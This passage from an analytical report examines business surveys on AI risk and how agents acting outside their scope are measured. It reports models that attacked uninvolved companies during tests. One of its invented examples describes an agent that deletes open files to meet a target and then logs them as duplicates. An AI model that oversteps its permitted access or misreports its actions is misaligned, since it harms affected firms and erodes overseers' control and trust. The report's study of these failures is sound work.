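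The evidence for cyber's first place is also firmer than the evidence for AI's ranking. In Allianz's own claims, ransomware made up 60% of the value of large cyber losses in the first half of 2025, while the report's chapter on AI contains no claims figures. Respondents may have voted for AI largely because of losses they expect but have not yet had.

### Security managers in PwC's survey

The consultancy PwC surveys executives about security every year and names each edition after the following year. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC questioned 3,934 executives from the business and technology sides of companies, spread over 71 countries, from May to July 2026. More than a third worked for companies with revenues of at least $5 billion. The previous two surveys were similar in size, with 3,887 respondents in 72 countries in 2025 (PwC, 2025) and 4,042 in 77 countries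 in 2024.

PwC asked security leaders which cyber threats their organisations were least prepared to address. Attacks on AI systems ranked first, with 50% putting them among their top five, ahead of cloud-related threats (40%), breaches at suppliers and other third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). Markovic (2026) reported the results in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, an article for the trade site Help Net Security.

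This is also a ranking, but of the threats companies are least prepared for. A security chief may fear ransomware most and still leave it off the list because the company has spent ten years on backups and drills. Attacks on AI systems are newer, so fewer companies have a routine for them. The 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of security leaders consider such attacks their greatest danger.

Answers also vary with the respondent's role. The threat from quantum computers, which might one day break current encryption, ranked seventh overall and fourth among chief information security officers. The security chief may not be in charge of AI. When PwC asked who was accountable for AI governance and risk, 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or unit, and 17% the security function.

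Eighty-four percent of security and finance leaders expect their cyber budgets to grow, up six points from a year earlier, and 58% of security leaders place AI among their top priorities for that budget. Much of this spending may have little to do with making AI safer, because a company can call AI a security budget priority whether it is buying an AI tool to spot intruders or protecting its own chatbot from them. PwC found that security teams' top uses for AI are detecting threats (50%), fraud (43%) and phishing (42%).

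Data protection and trust was the most common reason respondents gave for their spending plans, at 51%, but only 5% had fully put in place all the data safeguards that PwC asked about, down from 7% a year earlier. Missing safeguards matter particularly for AI, because an assistant with access to badly sorted files can pass on any of them.

### Their own AI or somebody else's

A safer model might have stopped the invented insurer's claims assistant from leaking files, but it would not have stopped the fraudster with the fake flood photographs, so companies need to spend differently on the two worries. Both must also be distinguished from a third case, in which the company's AI goes wrong without an attacker.

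The Allianz ranking combines the risks of a company's own AI use with those of other people's. Its AI option covers both a company's failed projects and outsiders' disinformation, while AI-driven attacks appear under cyber incidents. Springer Professional, a German specialist publisher, interpreted the result as reflecting both kinds of risk, noting that AI can hurt a company without any malice when managers base decisions on wrong information.

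Allianz's AI chapter also mixes AI risk with cyber risk. To show how much AI will cost companies, it uses answers to a question about protecting against cyber incidents, "including increasing AI-driven threats". Of those who answered, 47% expected to need a moderate investment and 43% a high one. The question's 1,395 respondents match the share of the sample that had chosen cyber as a top risk, so the 43% may have been thinking mainly of criminals.

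PwC's question about spending is more useful because it lists the two worries separately. Of the respondents, 46% said protection against AI-enabled attacks shapes their cyber spending, and 45% said the security of AI and autonomous agents does. This suggests that security managers are about as worried about criminals using AI as they are about weaknesses in their own AI systems.

PwC also asked security and risk leaders to rank the "AI-enabled attacks" they were least ready for. The top answers were botnets that run themselves (53%), adversarial attacks (52%) and data poisoning (52%). As Markovic explains the terms, an adversarial attack subtly alters an AI system's input so that it gives a wrong answer, and data poisoning adds misleading records to a model's training data. Both are attacks on AI systems and don't require the attacker to use AI, so the question's heading doesn't fit them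 well.

| Question | Result | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz: AI among the top three risks | 32% | Mixes a company's own AI with other people's |
| Allianz: cyber incidents among the top three risks | 42% | Mixes attacks with and without AI |
| PwC: spending shaped by AI-enabled attacks | 46% | Fear of other people's AI |
| PwC: spending shaped by securing AI and agents | 45% | Fear for the company's own AI |
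| PwC: least prepared for attacks on AI systems | 50% | Weak defences around the company's own AI |
| PwC: reliability and maturity as a barrier to autonomous defence | 55% | Doubt about the company's own AI, with no attacker needed |

The last row comes from questions about using AI agents to defend a company's networks. Of the respondents, 22% would let agents carry out defensive measures without human approval, 38% would allow partial autonomy, and 36% want people to lead with AI in support. More than half ranked the reliability and maturity of the technology among their top three reasons for holding back, and 46% ranked accountability and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. Respondents who chose reliability may mean that the agent makes mistakes or that it might do something nobody asked for, so the answer doesn't distinguish hallucination from misalignment. Still, these managers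 have a direct reason to pay for a better model, because they already want agents to quarantine phishing emails and remove malware, and doubts about the agents are their most common reason for not handing over more.

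## Surveys about AI agents that act outside their instructions

Before 2025, surveys about generative AI mainly covered what the software wrote and attacks that exploited it. As companies began to use agents, consultancies and security firms also began to ask about unwanted actions. McKinsey, for example, added an answer option about them in 2025. By the summer of 2026, other firms were asking managers whether an agent had exceeded its limits, whether anyone reviewed its work before it took effect, and how long it took to stop one.

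### KPMG's two series

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on governing AI, runs two quarterly surveys with almost the same name. The older one covers American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion and is small, with 130 respondents in late 2025 and 204 in spring 2026. The global one began in early 2026 with 2,110 senior leaders in 20 countries.

In KPMG's global survey, 75% of leaders were "somewhat or greatly concerned" about data security, privacy and risk, a widely repeated figure from *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026). Most of them chose the milder answer. According to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 33% expressed "great concern" in both the first and second quarters. Every other factor on the same chart, from investor pressure to energy use, rose by between four and seven points, but security was still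 the most common great concern.

The question was about what was influencing the company's AI strategy, so a finance chief who worried about staff pasting customer records into a chatbot could answer "great concern" without thinking about agents.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, merged the two surveys in its report. It presented the global 75% and the American finding that 44% named cyber risk and employee misuse as the respondents' own most serious problems. But KPMG had asked the Americans which AI challenge would be hardest for society as a whole between then and 2030. Other results from the two surveys also differ widely. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), 42% named cybersecurity among the greatest barriers to their AI strategy, compared with 80% of the American respondents a quarter earlier.

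The American survey has more waves and more questions about agents. The figures in the table come from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) and the reports for the three quarters after it. A dash means that those reports give no comparable figure for that quarter.

| American respondents | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 11% | 33% | 42% | 26% | 55% | 53% |
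| Have a person check agents' outputs, but not each action | – | 25% | 42% | – | 57% | 52% |
| Call cybersecurity a barrier to their AI goals | 68% | 68% | 78% | 80% | – | – |
| Call data quality a barrier to their AI goals | 37% | 56% | 82% | 65% | – | – |
| Expect people mainly to direct agents in two to three years | – | – | 76% | 27% | 57% | – |

Some of these changes are implausibly large. The share expecting people to direct agents fell by 49 points in one quarter and rose by 30 in the next. With 130 respondents in each wave, sampling error could shift a result by about 11 points between waves, so the rest must come from who answered or how they understood the question. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), Steve Chase, who leads the firm's AI work, similarly suggested that reported agent deployment fell from 42% to 26% because leaders had adopted stricter definitions of a true agent.

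The increase in human checking is more plausible because it appears in several related answers. In the third quarter of 2025, 61% of the American respondents said they weren't yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45% a quarter earlier. The share refusing agents access to sensitive data without oversight rose from 45% to 63%, and was still 60% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q4 2025* (2026). In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), 43% had also ruled out autonomous decisions in certain high-risk uses.

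Checking outputs works better against false statements than against unwanted actions. A clerk at the invented insurer who approves each letter from the claims assistant would catch a made-up policy term, but she wouldn't notice that the assistant had opened ten strangers' files while writing the letter, because nothing in the letter would show it.

KPMG's other questions about control also concern AI outputs. In the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), 47% of companies said they override an output when it conflicts with the law, and 43% when its confidence or quality score is too low. In the global survey for the same quarter, 35% had "very clear" guidance on when people should override AI. About half had delayed or scaled back agents because of cost, but KPMG published no matching figure for companies that had done so because of something an agent did.

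### EY's separate polls

EY, another large accountancy firm, has also surveyed executives about AI several times since early 2025, but the group it surveys keeps changing. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current models, although 72% had built AI into initiatives across the organisation. Executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies followed responsible-AI principles, though chief executives were more concerned than their colleagues. In a second wave in August and September 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries, and fewer than 2% had no plans to adopt the responsible-AI measures it listed.

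EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) was closer to the subject of agents than these questions about policies, but it covered a different group of respondents, 500 American technology leaders according to *The Velocity Paradox*, an article on the poll. Of these, 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. They reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight, and 45% of the leaders reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year.

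The leak figure could include agents that sent files to the wrong address, employees who pasted files into a chatbot, and suspicions that turned out to be false. EY also defined autonomous AI as systems able to perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which is far beyond the agents companies were using. It's therefore unclear what respondents had in mind when 97% called autonomous AI a high or essential priority.

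By September 2026 EY was surveying a third group, senior AI executives, and again reported that controls lagged behind the spread of autonomous systems (EY, 2026). The three polls covered different groups, so they can't show whether the gap is widening.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about what they let AI agents do. Some companies let an agent change live software or systems without human review if the change passes automated tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some changes of this kind in August 2026 or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

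Sampling error doesn't explain the 19-point fall. The August wave had 140 respondents, and 16% of their organisations had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. If 100 July respondents had agents, the 95% margin of error on the fall is about 12 points, which puts the fall between 7 and 31 points. If only 50 did, the range is 4 to 34 points. The result would be compatible with no change only if fewer than about 26 July respondents had agents, which is unlikely given that VentureBeat's preceding wave had 157 respondents.

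That calculation assumes two random samples from the same population, but VentureBeat surveyed readers and panel members who chose to take part, and it polled separate groups in July and August. Some companies may have answered both times, but the results don't track any company from one month to the next.

VentureBeat checked one difference between the two groups of respondents, the share with the final say on buying AI, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. Among these buyers at organisations with agents, the share allowing or planning to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. If buyers were as common among agent users as among all respondents, the share for non-buyers fell from roughly 65% to 50%. Buyers were more permissive in both months, so their larger share in August should have raised the overall figure.

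Another result suggests the groups differed in ways VentureBeat didn't adjust for. Use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom change testing software that fast, so a simpler explanation is that August's volunteers included more OpenAI customers.

July may also have been an unusually high month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of enterprises in the preceding wave allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that figure covers only organisations with agents, the fall to August is about 11 points, which could be sampling error. If it covers all 157 respondents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is about 20 points.

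In the July wave, companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed a customer were the most likely to be removing human review, at 85% according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). This contradicts the idea that a bad experience makes companies cautious. As with McKinsey's high performers, the companies that report the most trouble may be the ones that use agents most.

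### Counting agents that exceeded their scope

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees whether they had seen AI agents act outside their intended scope, and 65% said they had (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EMA prepared the study for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and the software interfaces they use.

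According to TechInformed, the 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss, caught before it had any impact. The sample also includes organisations that were still evaluating agents, so an agent that went wrong in a trial and harmed nobody could count. The 29% is the relevant figure for harm, and with 202 respondents, sampling error alone is about six points either way.

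EMA's number could also be too low. Just over a third of respondents knew of no such action and 1% were unsure. But 47% had no reliable list of the agents they were running, and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Many of the people who answered "no" therefore can't have had much basis for it. In the same survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat sure that their agents had no more access than they needed, though only 33% gave agents the minimum access for the job.

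The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, got a different number from a similar question. Its survey, which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, found that 53% of organisations had experienced scope violations, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. The other 39% presumably chose an answer in between or didn't know, so the problem could be reported as affecting 53% or 92% of organisations, depending on whether that group is counted.

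The largest of these surveys asked about control of AI in general. Vanson Bourne, a market research company, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, and 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Pogorelec's article *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) doesn't name the client, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy that probably paid for the survey.

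Respondents may have meant different things by "better". An equal 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of those people also wanted more effective controls, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. A manager frustrated by slow approval could agree with both statements.

More than half of the respondents said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. But Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which has always run without approval at each step. The figure for virtual agents and conversational AI, 59%, was only three points higher.

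The result closest to misbehaviour is smaller, with 25% of companies that had quickly deployed or scaled up AI reporting a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. That answer also covers a company that has lost track of which agents it owns, even if they all work as intended.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that a Meta model had done something similar. The Indian Express reported on Google in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. All three developers confirmed the incidents. The models were supposed to attack practice targets but went on to attack companies that had no part in the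 tests.

These were the most prominent cases yet of AI systems acting outside their intended limits, and they involved suppliers whose models many companies pay to use. To measure how these cases affected business opinion, a survey would need to ask similar people the same question before and after the news, with no other large change in between. No published survey meets all three conditions.

KPMG's global survey series comes closest to showing whether the incidents changed businesses' views. Its spring wave ended on 25 May, and each wave has more than 2,100 respondents, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in the share with "great concern" over security. But the next wave ran from 23 July to 26 August, according to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026). It opened a week before Anthropic's first disclosure and closed before the reports about Google. A comparison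 with spring would therefore include summer respondents who knew about the incidents and others who didn't. The question is also about data security in general.

VentureBeat's dates fit better, with one wave in July and another in August. If the disclosures had alarmed people, trust would be expected to fall in August, as it did. But VentureBeat polled different volunteers each time and didn't ask why they had changed their plans, so the timing only suggests a link. Later surveys are harder to interpret because on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and other industry leaders backed greater caution. Respondents in October may have been reacting to the essay, the incidents or both.

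The available figures give no sign of a general retreat from AI. Average planned spending on AI in KPMG's global survey rose from $188 million in the spring to $210 million in the summer (Sugue, *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security*, 2026). In October, nearly four in five chief executives in another KPMG survey still called AI a top investment priority for the next three years (Marketplace, *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, two new AI risks, a miscalculated AI strategy and displacement by competitors that use AI, entered the top five in the research firm Gartner's quarterly tracking of emerging risks (Gartner, 2026). Companies may have become more careful with agents while spending more on AI overall, but these three results can't show whether they did.

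### Four explanations for an unintended action

Suppose the invented insurer tells an agent to tidy its archive, and the agent deletes 200 claim files that are still open. A security manager who later receives EMA's questionnaire would tick "yes", but at least four different things could have happened.

The agent may have had poor permissions, for example if its job was only to flag old files but the IT department let it delete them because that was quicker to set up. The instructions may have been faulty, such as "remove anything nobody has touched since January", which would include a claim waiting for a court date. The agent may have made an error, such as reading 3 April as 4 March. Or it may have been misaligned, deleting files it knew were open to meet the manager's target for shrinking the archive, then recording them as duplicates.

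Permissions explain why the deletion was allowed, whereas the other three explain why the agent attempted it. One event can therefore have more than one cause, as the Claude incidents did. The misconfigured internet connection was a failure of permissions. The testers' instructions also falsely told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later judged some of the models' behaviour misaligned, including their disregard of evidence that their surroundings were real. A respondent could fairly describe the incidents in any of these three ways.

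Survey questions about scope also miss some misalignment. In the simulated customer-service operation in *EAIR*, agents overspent a shared budget through payments that each agent was allowed to make. An agent that closes valid claims to meet a target may likewise have every permission it needs. The security team would then see nothing unusual, and the company would answer "no" when asked whether an agent had exceeded its scope.

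The table shows which of the four causes could lead a company to answer "yes" to the main questions.

| Survey question | Misalignment | Poor permissions | Faulty instructions | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA: an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | Only if it crossed a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance: agents exceed their intended permissions | Only if it crossed a limit | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
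| VentureBeat: an agent or AI feature passed testing, then failed a customer | Yes, if someone noticed | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Vanson Bourne: loss of visibility, control or agent permissions | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| EY: confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| KPMG: concern about data security, privacy and risk | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically |

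Every question that could detect misalignment would also detect more ordinary problems. If 65 of 100 companies answer "yes" to EMA's question, misalignment might be involved in two of them or in forty, and the published figure would be the same.

To separate the causes, a survey would have to ask about one event at a time, such as the most serious unwanted action of the past year:

- How did the company find out: a log, an automatic alert, or a complaint from outside?
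- Could the agent have done it with only the access its task required? If not, permissions were part of the cause.
- Would a competent new employee have done the same after reading the same instructions? If so, the instructions were at fault.
- Had the agent read an email, document or web page that told it to act this way? That would make it an attack.
- Did the agent's records show that it had information that the action was wrong or forbidden, and did it conceal the action or repeat it after a correction?
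- Did the action recur when engineers corrected the instructions, or removed the target, and ran the task again?

The last two questions help distinguish error from misalignment. An agent that misread a date should stop deleting files once it has the right date. Correcting the date won't stop an agent that knows the files are open and deletes them whenever there is a target to meet. The evidence may still be uncertain, because an agent's written account of its reasoning may not show what caused the action. Even with the full records of its own models, Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly an operational failure.

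Most deployers have much less evidence. Nearly half of EMA's respondents couldn't easily reconstruct a month of one agent's activity, so they couldn't answer the question about records. A rerun requires engineers and a safe copy of the system. Researchers would learn more about causes from a smaller study of companies with good logs than from another poll of thousands of executives.

For now, companies mostly treat the problem as one of control. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of companies require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Claw Times reported that preventing unauthorised actions was the top priority in every wave of an earlier VentureBeat security survey, at 68% to 72%. These measures are sensible whatever the cause, since an agent without permission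 to delete files can't delete them by mistake or on purpose, but they don't make the agent any less inclined to try.

In its August survey, VentureBeat asked 140 respondents which investment in agent reliability would grow most over the next year. Human review came first with 30%, followed by tools for monitoring live systems with 26% and automated testing with 21%. Safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should and follows the rules, drew 11%, or about 15 people. Another 11% expected no increase in their reliability budget.

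## How far the survey trends can be trusted

In May and June 2026, 89% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. In August, the US Census Bureau found that 22% of American businesses did, and 42% of those with 250 or more employees, according to Saeri and colleagues. Both figures could be right, because McKinsey surveyed people in 97 countries who chose to fill in an online questionnaire, while the Census Bureau sampled American firms of every size from its own business register.

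The gap affects the risk figures too, because McKinsey puts its risk questions only to respondents who say their organisations use AI. If those organisations are unusual, McKinsey's results on inaccuracy and cybersecurity may not apply to businesses in general.

### From 22% to 89%

A survey that counts people, as McKinsey's does, will tend to give a higher figure for AI use than one that counts firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. For example, if one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each don't, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does.

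In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Counting workers instead of firms raises the share by 14 points, which leaves most of the gap with McKinsey's figure unexplained.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives also weights firms by their number of employees, and its figure for November 2025 was 78%. Allen compared this with the Census Bureau's 18% of firms and judged that the make-up of the samples was probably the biggest cause of the difference. But the gap is still 46 points when both surveys weight by employment, so firm size can't explain all of it.

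The share of large organisations in McKinsey's sample doesn't fully explain its 89% figure for AI use either. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Even if all of those organisations used AI, about 83% of the others would have to use it too for the total to reach 89% (leaving aside McKinsey's country weights).

McKinsey's mix of industries also raises the figure. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 15% of McKinsey's 2023 respondents worked in technology, media and telecoms, a sector with about 2.6% of American jobs. Construction companies seemed to be missing. By 2026 McKinsey had 88 respondents from engineering and construction, but about one in six respondents still worked in technology, media and telecoms. The Census Bureau's industry figures for spring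 2026 range from 39.7% in the information sector to 6.8% in mining and oil and gas extraction.

Yet even among very large American firms in information, finance and professional services, where AI is most common, the Census working paper found that only 50% to 60% used it, or 60% to 70% when weighted by employment. The rest of the gap probably arises because managers at AI-using companies are more likely to respond to the survey. That alone would turn 42% into 89% only if they were about eleven times as likely to respond as managers elsewhere. If the true figure among the kind of companies McKinsey reaches were 65%, they would have to be about four times as likely, which is a large difference but believable for a long questionnaire about AI.

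Official figures from Europe are higher than the American ones but also well below 89%. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, cites a figure of 20% for firms of that size in 2025 from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

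| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries | 89% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employees | 78% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 250 or more employees | 55% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms with 250 or more employees | 49% |
| Census Bureau, August 2026 | US firms with 250 or more employees | 42% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | US firms, weighted by employees | 32% |
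| Census Bureau, August 2026 | All US firms with employees | 22% |

The official surveys also differ in method. Eurostat asks about a list of named AI technologies, while the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks. The OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence* attributes part of the variation between countries to measurement, so the table doesn't prove that large American firms lag behind European ones.

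### The Census Bureau's change of question

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a plumber who used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, and Allen's growth figures imply about 9.6% in September 2025.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", so a plumber who used AI only for office work could now answer yes. The national share of businesses reporting AI use rose to 17.3%, according to the research group EIG. That was an increase of nearly eight points in about two months, twice the increase over the whole previous year. The share rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services, according to Allen. Few factories can have adopted AI that autumn,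 so most of the change came from counting office work.

Comparing headlines about AI use at large companies would be very misleading because the survey's wording changed. Holmes's *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* reported that, under the old wording, use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from roughly 15% in June 2025 to around 11% by the end of August. In January 2026 it was 33%. Only the figures collected since November 2025 are comparable with one another, and for large firms they rose from that 33% to 37% in the spring and 42% in August.

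McKinsey's trend line for AI use combines four definitions. In 2017 McKinsey counted organisations that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and in 2018 and 2019 those that had built at least one AI capability into their processes or products. From 2020 it counted those that had adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has counted those that regularly use AI in at least one. The latest definition sounds stricter than the one before, yet the share of organisations using AI rose from 78% to 88% when McKinsey introduced it, so that increase is probably real.

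### Why companies stay away from AI

Official surveys, unlike McKinsey's, ask companies that don't use AI for their reasons.

The Census Bureau has surveyed American firms twice, once before and once after it changed the main question. Bonney and colleagues (2024) reported the first round, and *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, an analysis by the loan-comparison company LendingTree, gives results from the second. This report takes Eurostat's figures from the Bulgarian analysis.

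| Reason for not using AI | US, Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | US, Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | EU, 2024 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable (US) or not useful (EU) | 80.9% | 61.6% | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| Lack of knowledge of AI (US) or of expertise (EU) | 7.3% | 22.0% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Privacy or data protection | 6.6% | 20.7% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Legal restrictions (US) or unclear legal consequences (EU) | – | 2.8% | 52.5% | 53.6% |

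The American and European results look very different, mainly because the agencies ask different firms. The Census Bureau asks every firm that doesn't plan to use AI in the next six months. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, puts that group at about 56% of American businesses in the latest round. The Eurostat percentages cover only firms that had considered AI and didn't use it, which made up 11.1% of EU firms with ten or more employees. They therefore leave out firms that never considered using AI, which the American figures include.

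The firms that cited legal uncertainty were 53.6% of those that had considered AI but didn't use it, and about 6% of all the EU firms surveyed. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, used all firms as the base and found 7.5% for medium-sized firms and 8.1% for large ones. She also inferred that European companies recognise AI's usefulness, because only about 2% called it not useful. The 2% figure doesn't support this, because most of the firms in her base either used AI already or had never considered it, so they had no occasion to choose that answer.

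In the United States, the share of respondents citing privacy tripled in two years. The group answering also shrank, from about 71% of firms to 56%, as more firms adopted AI or planned to. But firms citing privacy also grew as a share of all American businesses, from about 5% to about 12%, so the increase doesn't come only from unworried firms leaving the group.

The reported rise in privacy concern among American non-users may come partly from a change in the question. In the first round, the Census Bureau asked why a firm wouldn't use AI to produce goods or services, and a bakery could answer that AI wasn't applicable to making bread. In the second, it asked about every business function, including emails and accounts, where concern about customer data makes more sense. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) also records minor changes to the wording and to which firms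 saw which questions. Privacy concern has probably grown among these firms, but no one can tell by how much.

Firms gave similar reasons in other official surveys. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that British firms most often cited no identified need and limited skills. Fewer cited ethical concerns, but those that did rated them the most significant barrier, ahead of cost and unclear regulation. Statistics Canada found in the second quarter of 2026 that AI was "not relevant" to 41.4% of businesses with one to four employees, compared with 21.3% of those with 100 or more. The Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that euro-area firms that used AI little or not at all most often cited a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

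Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether industries with such concerns adopt less AI, using Eurostat data on 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. Industries that reported more trouble with skills, data and compatibility did adopt less, and this link strengthened over time, while the link with legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened. Firms can therefore name data protection more often, as they did in 2025, even as it becomes a weaker predictor of which industries adopt AI. Cette and colleagues call the evidence on timing suggestive. They also warn that cause may run the other way, since firms that use more AI discover which skills they lack.

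None of these answer lists includes hallucination or misalignment. The closest American options are that the technology isn't mature enough and that earlier use of AI didn't meet expectations. In the latest round, 3.2% of firms not planning to use AI chose the second option, which suggests that few American firms have tried AI and given it up because it performed badly. However, a manager who has only read about AI inventing court cases might have chosen "not applicable".

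### Sampling error: the top two risks of 2023

In April 2023, 913 respondents answered McKinsey's risk questions, and 56% called inaccuracy relevant, against 53% for cybersecurity. McKinsey's chart therefore put inaccuracy first. A different 913 people would have given slightly different percentages. For a random sample, 95% of such results fall within this distance of the true share:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

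With 913 respondents, the margin of error is 3.2 points for both inaccuracy (56%) and cybersecurity (53%). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 59% for inaccuracy and from 50% to 56% for cybersecurity.

The ranges for inaccuracy and cybersecurity overlap, but this doesn't quite settle which ranked higher, because the same people answered both questions. Only respondents who ticked exactly one of the two risks affect the gap between them. If the two answers were unrelated, about half the respondents did so, and inaccuracy's three-point lead has a margin of error of 4.6 points, so cybersecurity could easily have been ahead. If 45% of respondents ticked both, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points and inaccuracy's lead just holds. McKinsey didn't publish how many ticked both, so the order is uncertain.

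The true margins of error are also wider than the formula gives because McKinsey's GDP weighting counts some respondents more than others. If the weighted sample were equivalent to 600 equally weighted responses, each margin would be about four percentage points. The formula also assumes a random sample, but McKinsey's respondents were not randomly chosen.

Official figures for large firms also rest on small samples. The Census Bureau doesn't sample large businesses more heavily than small ones, and at the end of 2025 only about 440 of its roughly 20,000 replies per wave (2.2%) came from firms with 250 or more employees. If as many replied in the summer of 2025, the reported fall from 15% to 11% has a margin of error of 4.4 points and may have been chance. The rise from 33% to 42% in 2026 has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so it probably wasn't chance.

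Sampling error can't explain the largest changes in McKinsey's series. The share of respondents who reported mitigating inaccuracy rose by 22 points between 2023 and 2025, with a margin of error of about four points, so any doubts about that rise must concern who answered or what McKinsey asked.

### Composition: an average that falls on its own

McKinsey's surveys ask only organisations that use AI whether they consider a risk relevant, and the share using AI rose from 50% in 2022 to 89% in 2026. The published figure for a risk can therefore fall even if no company changes its mind. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies adopt AI early and 60% of them, or 30, consider a risk relevant. The published figure is 60%. If another 39 companies then adopt AI and 40% of them, or about 16, consider the risk relevant, the figure falls to about 51%.

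The same arithmetic can hide a real increase. If concern among the early adopters had meanwhile risen from 60% to 70%, the published figure would still have fallen, to about 57%.

Companies in McKinsey's surveys that adopted AI later probably manage fewer risks than the early adopters, since the heaviest users of AI report managing the most. The later adopters should therefore have lowered the average number of risks managed, which strengthens the evidence that it rose between 2022 and 2025.

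Some companies also stop using AI. Bonney and colleagues (2024) found that among American firms using AI in the winter of 2023–24, 14.5% didn't expect to be using it six months later and 17.6% didn't know. If a retailer gives up its chatbot because the chatbot kept inventing discounts, McKinsey stops asking that retailer about risk. To remove both effects, McKinsey would have to publish results for organisations that used AI in both of the years it compares.

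### Wording: a concern that appears with its box

McKinsey first offered "unauthorized or unintended action" as an option in 2025, and 28% of respondents chose it. Because there is no earlier figure to compare it with, the result can't show whether the concern was new.

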